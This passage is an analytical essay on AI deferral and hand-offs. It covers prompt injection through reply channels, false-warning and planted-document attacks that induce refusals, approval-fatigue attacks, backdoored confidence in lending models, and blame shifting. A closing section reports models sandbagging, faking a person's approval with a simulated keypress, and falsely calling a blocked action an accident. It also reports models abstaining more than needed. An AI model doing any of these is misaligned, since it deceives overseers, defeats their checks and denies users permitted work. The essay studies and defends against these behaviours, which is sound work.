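Sehwag and colleagues describe several ways that hostile text could get into the reply to an agent's question. A user might look up the answer in a shared document that an attacker has edited, and paste in more than they meant to. An agent might ask a question in a Slack channel where any member can respond. Or the software that delivers the reply might assemble it from sources an attacker can influence.

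The benchmark's success rates apply once the hostile text is already in the reply, alongside a correct answer to the question, so they don't measure how often any of this would work. A user who pastes text from a document might well spot an instruction to send their bank details to a stranger.

In other respects, the rates may be too low. Each scenario has one missing detail and one question, but real conversations can have several of both, which gives an attacker more openings. The attackers also didn't adapt to how each agent asks questions. Agents that asked in ordinary text instead of using the special tool got one reminder and were then left out of the comparison.

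Sehwag and colleagues tried two defences on the Gemini models. A prompt guard scans each message and removes the parts that look like an attack. After the reply arrives, a tool filter removes tools that the task does not seem to need. The table shows how often attacks through the reply succeeded, and how often the agent completed its task after a harmless reply.

| Model and defence | Attack succeeded | Task completed after a harmless reply |
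|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no defence | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt guard | 27.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, tool filter | 23.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no defence | 24.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt guard | 12.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tool filter | 19.3% | 68.8% |

With Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt guard prevented only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it more than halved the number of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The answer and the hostile instruction are often in the same message, so it is hard to remove the instruction without damaging the answer. The tool filter reduced task completion less, but it cannot remove a tool that the task requires, so an agent that needs to send one email can also send another to the attacker.

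### Traffic cones and harmless boxes

An outsider can also exploit a system's caution without giving it any instructions. In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel disabled driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, in protest against the city being used as a testing ground. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes one car that switched on its flashing lights and stayed where it was. The group had disabled Waymo and Cruise cars this way dozens of times over a few months.

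According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, each car was stuck until a technician came to reset it. The activists found that company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes. A reporter for Mission Local watched the activists stop one car from each company in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the protests had little impact on its fleet. State regulators later voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

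The cones therefore did limited damage to the companies, but with a few seconds' work, two people could occupy a crew for much longer. A car stopped in the middle of a street also gets in the way of other road users.

Neither company told KQED why a cone could disable its cars. The problem is harder to fix than it looks, because a car with an unexplained object on its bonnet has good reason to stay still. In the Cruise crash that October, the car moved while someone was underneath it. Programming cars to ignore objects touching them would stop cones from disabling them but make that kind of accident more likely.

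Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *Too Afraid to Drive* that driving software could stop for objects that were not in its way. They tested three planning programs from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine flaws that an attacker could exploit with ordinary objects or vehicles. Seven of these flaws could make a car stop permanently. In simulations, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles completely off the road were enough. One program left a safety margin around every obstacle, including those outside the lane, so it calculated that an open lane was too narrow.

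Help from a person doesn't always end such a stop. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck, without any attack, near cones that were not blocking its path. The car called for remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and the passenger lost more than ten minutes before a crew arrived.

### Planted documents and false warnings

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) studied systems that retrieve relevant documents from a collection before answering a question. It showed that adding a single document to the collection could make a system decline to answer a particular question, supposedly because it lacked information or because an answer would be unsafe. A business might do this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary.

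A refusal attracts less suspicion than a false answer, because it contains nothing to check and language models often refuse anyway. Models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable to the attack. But the attacker must know how the user will phrase the question, and the most novel version requires many trial queries. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes a less obvious variant in which the planted text leads the model to hedge or ask the user for unnecessary clarification. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that an attacker could also block legitimate requests by triggering false alarms in safety filters.

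*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested AI agents on 51 pairs of tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with a false compliance warning planted in material that the agent would read. The warning was labelled as unverified and from an outside source, and official records showed no restriction, so the agent should have gone ahead. The table shows how often a model completed the clean task but failed the version with the false warning, first with its usual instructions and then with an added instruction to stop at any sign of risk.

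| Model | Usual instructions | Told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the clean tasks with either set of instructions, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the problem. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, a milder instruction to check requests carefully greatly improved the same model's score. A developer could add a cautious instruction, see better results on a benchmark that has no attacker, and make the agent much easier for an attacker to stop. For GPT-5.4, some of the failures may be unrelated to the warning, because the cautious instruction also lowered its success on clean tasks from 88% to 71%.

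The models may have reacted more to alarming words than to actual risk. Xiao described the same legal restriction both as an explicit warning and as a set of plain facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven tasks with the warning and in none with the facts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed smaller differences in the same direction. An outsider could stop a model like this with a fake warning, and the model may also overlook a real problem that nobody has labelled. But seven tasks is a very small sample, the explicit version also told the agent what not to do, and DeepSeek showed no difference in a second set of tasks about publishing documents.

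### Overloading the people in reserve

When a system stops, someone usually has to take over, and an attacker can aim to use up that person's time. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) gave an early demonstration with image classifiers. A separate program, called a certifier, checked whether small changes to an image could alter the classifier's answer. If it could not rule this out, the system abstained and turned to a fallback, such as a human reviewer.

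Lorenz and colleagues tampered with the classifier's training so that the certifier would fail to certify any image with a particular mark. Adding poisoned examples equal to 1% of the training data cut the share of marked images that passed the check by up to 95 percentage points. Unmarked images were mostly unaffected, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose the tampering.

They also give a simple formula for the cost. If the system abstains on a share $a$ of cases, the average cost of a case is

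$$c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

One of their examples is an app store that scans new apps for malware. Suppose an automated scan costs a tenth of a cent and a manual review costs $5. If the scanner abstains on 2% of apps, the average cost per app is about 10 cents. If an attacker raises this to 50%, the average is about $2.50, and a store that receives 10,000 apps a day needs 5,000 manual reviews a day instead of 200. Developers who have done nothing wrong then wait in the same queue. The Waymo blackout produced a similar backlog by accident, but an attacker can cause one at the worst time.

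*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that alter a case so that the system sends it to a particular expert. An expert who is paid per case could use such an attack to collect more fees.

Others may want to get a harmful action approved. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action among many harmless ones, hoping that approval fatigue will lead the reviewer to approve it. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of missing a harmful action rose by two percentage points with each review, up to 80%.

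When the guard sent 88% of harmless actions for review, an attacker who added 50 harmless actions caused 44 reviews, and the attack succeeded about 40% of the time. When the guard sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. With 250 added actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard.

No people took part, so these results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The attack simulation also assumes that the harmful action always reaches the reviewer, but a guard that asks less often may let it through without review. In a different simulation of fatigue, Kodathala and colleagues found that 35% of attacks succeeded when the agent asked about every action, compared with 62% when it never asked. Reducing needless prompts is worthwhile only if the system still asks about dangerous actions.

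An attacker can also target the reviewers' equipment rather than their attention. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that flooding the computer system they use could leave them unable to see what the AI is doing or to intervene.

All of this puts pressure on operators to turn the safeguard off. Customers lose the service, staff spend time on false alarms, and the harm that the safeguard prevents is much less visible. Many Claude Code users have already disabled permission checks without an attacker provoking them. An attacker could exploit this pressure by triggering false alarms until the operator relaxes the rules, then attempting something dangerous.

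### Checking and limiting replies

The most direct defence against a hostile reply is to check who sent it. An agent can accept answers only from the user's signed-in account, instead of from anyone in a shared channel. This keeps strangers out, but it also prevents a colleague who knows the answer from helping while the user is away. The check also doesn't stop the real user from pasting in text that an attacker wrote.

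Siegel therefore recommends treating every reply as potentially untrusted, whichever channel it comes through. An agent still has to use the replies it asks for, but it can use them only to fill in the missing detail and require separate approval for any new action. In the yoga class example, the agent could use the reply to work out which class to look up, but not as permission to email anyone. Users would face an extra prompt whenever they did want to add a request.

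Software can enforce part of this rule by accepting only the kind of answer the agent asked for. For example, it can have the user pick a date from a calendar or a recipient from a list of contacts. Sehwag and colleagues did not test this defence, but many of their questions could probably have used it, because the missing detail in about two-thirds of their scenarios was a date or time, a recipient, a destination or an identifier.

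A form loses the condition in a reply such as "Friday, unless it costs more than $300". It also doesn't verify that a correctly formatted answer is honest. An attacker who controls the reply could enter their own account number in the account number field, so a payment still needs an approval prompt that shows where the money is going.

Restricting free text can also help against false warnings. Xiao began with 63 pairs of tasks but could not use 12 of them because the tools discarded the planted text before the agent could read it. However, this restriction would also discard a colleague's genuine note that a file must not be deleted.

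### Limits and fallbacks

A system can limit how often it asks for approval. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attacker who sends approval prompts repeatedly until the person gives in. The attack always worked without limits, but it worked 45% to 60% of the time when the software restricted the rate of prompts, allowed only one to be pending and locked the agent out after several refusals. The limits reduce the number of attempts, but the person can still approve one by mistake.

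Developers also have to decide what happens when the limit is reached. An attacker can reach it deliberately, which halts the agent if the software then blocks everything, or clears the way for a harmful action if the software then lets everything through. It makes sense to block severe or irreversible actions and to use a safe default for the rest, such as saving a draft instead of publishing it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) leaves even the limit itself, a cap on requests per session, to future work.

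A fallback that does not need a person avoids the queue. Lorenz and colleagues suggest a simpler model that is harder to manipulate, or a set of fixed rules, although either would usually be less accurate. Attackers can also target a second automated check. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can stall the AI models that check agents' actions, and that a time limit does not solve this because the system must then either let unchecked actions through or deny service.

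An agent can avoid stopping for a false warning by looking for confirmation first. Xiao added labels showing where each piece of information came from and told the agents to check any untrusted warning against official records or the content itself. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, DeepSeek V4 Pro's completion rate rose from 27% with the cautious instruction to 100%, Gemini 3 Flash's from 13% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. Forging the label on the false warning made little difference, because the agents could still see that the official records showed no problem.

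Much of that improvement came from reversing the harm done by the cautious instruction. Gemini 3 Flash had already completed all 15 tasks with its usual instructions. The gains were smaller in the publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4's completion rate rose from 31% to 38%. Xiao supplied accurate labels for the main test, whereas a real system would have to work out which sources to trust. An attacker who could change the official records could still stop the agents almost every time, and an agent with no other information would be right to stop.

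A system that checks warnings may also dismiss real ones. Xiao tested this with seven publishing tasks in which the material really was confidential. Compared with the usual instructions, leaks under the checking procedure fell from four to one for Gemini 3 Flash and from three to two for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but rose from two to three for GPT-5.4. These numbers are too small to show whether checking makes leaks more or less likely, so a developer who adopts it should test it on genuine warnings as well as false ones.

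## How operators and models can use deferral as an excuse

The company that runs an AI system can build doubt into the model itself, without having to trick it into deferring as an outsider would. A lender that rejects too many applicants from one group may attract a regulator's attention. If its model instead gives those applicants low confidence scores, the lender can send them to a slow manual review with extra requirements, and some will give up without being rejected. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lender could do this without making its model less accurate, and describes an audit designed to catch it.

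### Doubt made to order

The lender starts with an ordinary model and trains it further. For most applicants, the training still rewards the model for giving the correct outcome a high probability. For the applicants the lender wants to avoid, it rewards the model for giving the correct outcome only slightly more than an equal share. With $C$ possible outcomes, the target probability is

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

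where $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the lender chooses. A loan has two possible outcomes, repaid or not, so $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gives 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6.

Suppose the lender's software defers whenever the model is less than 70% sure. The original model gave a reliable applicant a 95% chance of repaying, so the software would have approved the loan. The altered model gives the same applicant 60%, so the software sends the application to manual review. The model still predicts repayment, because 60% is above 50%, so an auditor who only checks how often its predictions come true will find nothing wrong.

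An auditor who also checks the model's calibration can find the problem. The auditor collects records of applicants with known outcomes, runs the model on them and sorts them into bands by confidence. Suppose 100 applicants fall in the band around 60%. Forty of them are hard to judge, and the model gets 24 of those right. The other 60 are the lender's targets, and it gets 56 of those right. That makes 80 correct out of 100, when a well-calibrated model would get about 60. The gap is about 20 percentage points, so the model fails if the auditor tolerates a gap of up to ten.

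The lender may not want to reveal its model, and the auditor can't trust the lender to report the scores honestly. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to one model in a way that prevents it from switching to another undetected. It then proves that this model produced every score in the audit, and the auditor learns only whether all the bands were within the limit. Similar proofs for real applicants would show that the lender uses the same model on its customers. The auditor still needs the confidence check, because the committed model may itself contain the artificial doubt.

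The table covers four of the five tests that Rabanser and colleagues ran. The last column shows the gap between confidence and accuracy in the band where they placed the targeted group.

| Prediction | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 11 points |
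| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 9 points |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 33 points |
| Type of object in a photograph | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 58 points |

Accuracy within the targeted groups changed by less than 0.2 points, so even an auditor who checked each group's accuracy separately would have missed the attack. Averaging the gap over all the bands would also have been a weak test. In the loan data, the targeted group was so small that the average gap rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 points.

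The lender can make the attack harder to detect by lowering confidence less, but more of the targeted applicants may then score above the cut-off. Targeting people who are scarce in the auditor's data is a more promising way to escape detection. A random sample of 1,000 applicants from the loan data would include only about 22 people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from the audit data, the attack became harder to detect. Small samples can also make a well-calibrated model look as if its confidence had been lowered. If only ten applicants fall in the 60% band, such a model will be right about eight or more of them roughly 17% of the time.

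The time needed for each proof limits the sample size for larger models. Proofs for the loan model took 0.42 seconds per applicant, or seven minutes for 1,000 applicants. Proofs for the age-estimation model would take about 333 seconds per photograph, or almost four days for 1,000 photographs.

The audit's result does not prove intent, since a model can fail because it was poorly calibrated by accident, and a lender acting in bad faith can pass. The lender could leave its model alone and avoid collecting the information it would need to judge the applicants it doesn't want. The model's uncertainty about them would then be real, and its 60% would be accurate.

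### Unequal deferral without intent

A lender with no bad motive can end up in the same position, because some groups have shorter or patchier credit histories. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that sending uncertain cases to unaided human review could then break British discrimination law. Under the Equality Act, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A confidence cut-off is a neutral rule, and manual review can be a disadvantage because it takes longer and depends more on the individual loan officer. This argument depends on the rule's effect, so an applicant would not have to prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

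To defend the cut-off, the lender would have to show that manual review reduces errors and that no less discriminatory option would work. Sargeant and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including correcting the model's calibration, setting different cut-offs for different groups, and showing the loan officer the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. They prefer the warning on legal grounds but leave open whether it improves decisions. There are reasons to doubt it. In the wildlife and hospital experiments, people did worse when they saw an AI's wrong prediction. Sargeant and colleagues also cite research that found that when loan officers overruled a model, most of their changes were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off.

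Their paper is a legal analysis, so it does not measure how often cut-offs disadvantage anyone. An earlier experiment showed another way that abstaining can widen the gap between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let models abstain on uncertain cases in five collections of images and text. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five, but it rose most for groups where it was already high. In a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the group with the next lowest.

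In a test on photographs of faces, abstaining more often lowered accuracy for the group with the worst results. The model tended to be confident when it was wrong about that group, so it under-deferred, keeping the cases it most needed to hand over. Similarly, a model that reads chest X-rays may learn to associate fluid around the lung with the tube that doctors use to drain it, and then miss the fluid in patients not yet treated. Training the models to be about equally accurate for every group greatly reduced these gaps, but it required knowing each person's group during training.

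A system can defer more often for one group than for another without being unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. The models abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. They abstained on 15% to 18% of cases for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. An auditor should compare groups on cases of similar difficulty before deciding that a system treats one unfairly.

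Deferring an unbalanced set of cases can also make the reviewers less accurate. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that people made more mistakes on whichever type of case made up most of what they received. An exploratory analysis suggests that after a long run of identical answers, people start to think the next one should be different. This could add to the harm in the lending example, where most of the targeted applicants would repay. An honest loan officer who has approved many in a row might wrongly reject the next.

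Developers can also design the abstention rule to reduce such gaps. A method in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) holds back predictions that look discriminatory as well as those that are uncertain. In a test on reoffending data from Wisconsin, it reduced differences in error rates between demographic groups. The method still relies on a reviewer who is less biased than the model.

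### Blame that moves with the hand-off

Whoever takes over a decision tends to get the blame if it goes wrong, even if they had little chance to prevent the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

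One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The automated system received data on the water level in the steam generator, but the control room had no direct display of it. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, overruling the automated system without seeing the data it was receiving. A presidential commission criticised the plant's management and design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

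The Uber crash in Tempe is a less clear case. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* explains that the car's design relied on the safety driver to step in during an emergency. The driver looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, deserved some of the blame. But Uber had made the driver the last safeguard and had done too little to make sure the driver was paying attention.

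Operators can use an approval prompt to shift blame even if the prompt never appears. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service failed, and the Financial Times attributed the failure to Amazon's AI tools. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company replied that its coding tool Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". In a statement, Amazon called the cause "user error" and said the failure had affected a single service in one region.

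Amazon is right that excessive permissions can cause trouble with any tool, but an employer is also responsible for the permissions its employees have. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which addresses a weakness in the company's process more than one engineer's mistake.

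*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns of the same pattern in hospitals, where a nurse assigned to check a chatbot's advice may be blamed for missing a dangerous drug recommendation. Such blame is hard to justify when one person has to check a long stream of outputs. Given the results from Anthropic's testers, a company that relies on approvals alone should expect many to fail, whoever the approver is.

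A hand-off can also make responsibility clearer by recording who agreed to what. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that organisations can still hold people accountable for decisions that involve AI, as long as those people have real discretion and something to lose. A person in a moral crumple zone lacks that discretion but can still be punished.

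A manager can fairly be held responsible for approving Sarah Smith's bonus if they saw the full details and had time to refuse. It would be unfair to hold them responsible if they saw only "Allow payroll action?", and the company that designed the prompt should then bear more of the blame.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes instead that the people who configure an agent should bear all the responsibility. This would stop companies from blaming the agent's "judgement", but it seems to go too far, since it would excuse a manager who knowingly approved a fraudulent payment. The paper's other proposal is more convincing. Investigators would rely on records that the surrounding software made at the time, because an agent's later explanation of its behaviour may be wrong.

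### Could a model feign doubt?

A model could claim to be unsure to avoid a long task, or ask for approval so that a person shares the blame. Training might encourage this if it rewarded hand-offs and penalized them only slightly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance by a model "sandbagging". There seems to be no published case of a model feigning doubt in order to defer, but there is evidence of models expressing too much doubt and hiding information they have.

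*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on true-or-false logic questions. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a possible answer, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead had almost the same effect. When the researchers removed the extra option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models answered about 66% correctly. Yet when asked why they had abstained, the models attributed it to the question rather than their own ability at least 94% of the time.

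Ling and colleagues' conclusion that the models could answer these questions is only partly true. Guessing would score 50%, so a model that can answer just 32% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 66%. When the models had to choose true or false, they got about 79% of the full set right, so the questions they avoided were harder than average, and their uncertainty had some basis even though it was exaggerated. The effect of an irrelevant word suggests that the avoidance was a habit from training more than a strategy.

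Other evidence suggests that abstention can follow a model's real confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied GPT-4o, an older model, and found that its confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty did. A ten-point rise in confidence made the model about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain.

The reasons models give for abstaining are less reliable. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 "I don't know" responses from models that lost points for wrong answers in training. Some models gave up because of the effort involved rather than a real obstacle. Models trained with a high penalty for wrong answers more often described the problem itself as too difficult. An agent's explanation for a hand-off may therefore reflect how its developers trained it as well as what went wrong.

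Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the clearest examples of deliberate concealment, which come from early versions of the model. In one case, the model found the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method. It then worked out its own answer and reasoned that it should make sure the result "wasn't too accurate". This resembles feigned inability, but the model still did the task and was hiding that it had broken a rule.

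Another early version faked a person's approval. It started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated the keypress needed to accept that agent's permission prompt. In a third case, a model limited to read-only actions tried to post a comment using a command falsely labeled as a dry run. When the software blocked the command, the model claimed that the attempt had been an accident.

Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 interactions, and its monitoring did not detect any sandbagging. It believes the models were trying to finish their tasks by improper means rather than pursuing a hidden goal. In the last two cases, they were trying to get around a check, much like the agents that act and then claim to have held back. Developers who see an approval in a log should therefore check that it came from a person's account, not the agent's own software.

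Developers can look for false doubt by adapting the test for a dishonest lender. They can have an agent attempt a sample of the tasks it handed over, in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm, and compare its success rate with its stated confidence. If its stated confidence was 60% but it succeeds 90% of the time, it is deferring too often. This would not show whether the agent was feigning doubt or was underconfident, and a model that suspected a test could fail on purpose. Developers can also compare long and short tasks on which the agent succeeds equally often, since an agent that defers to avoid work should hand over more of the long ones.
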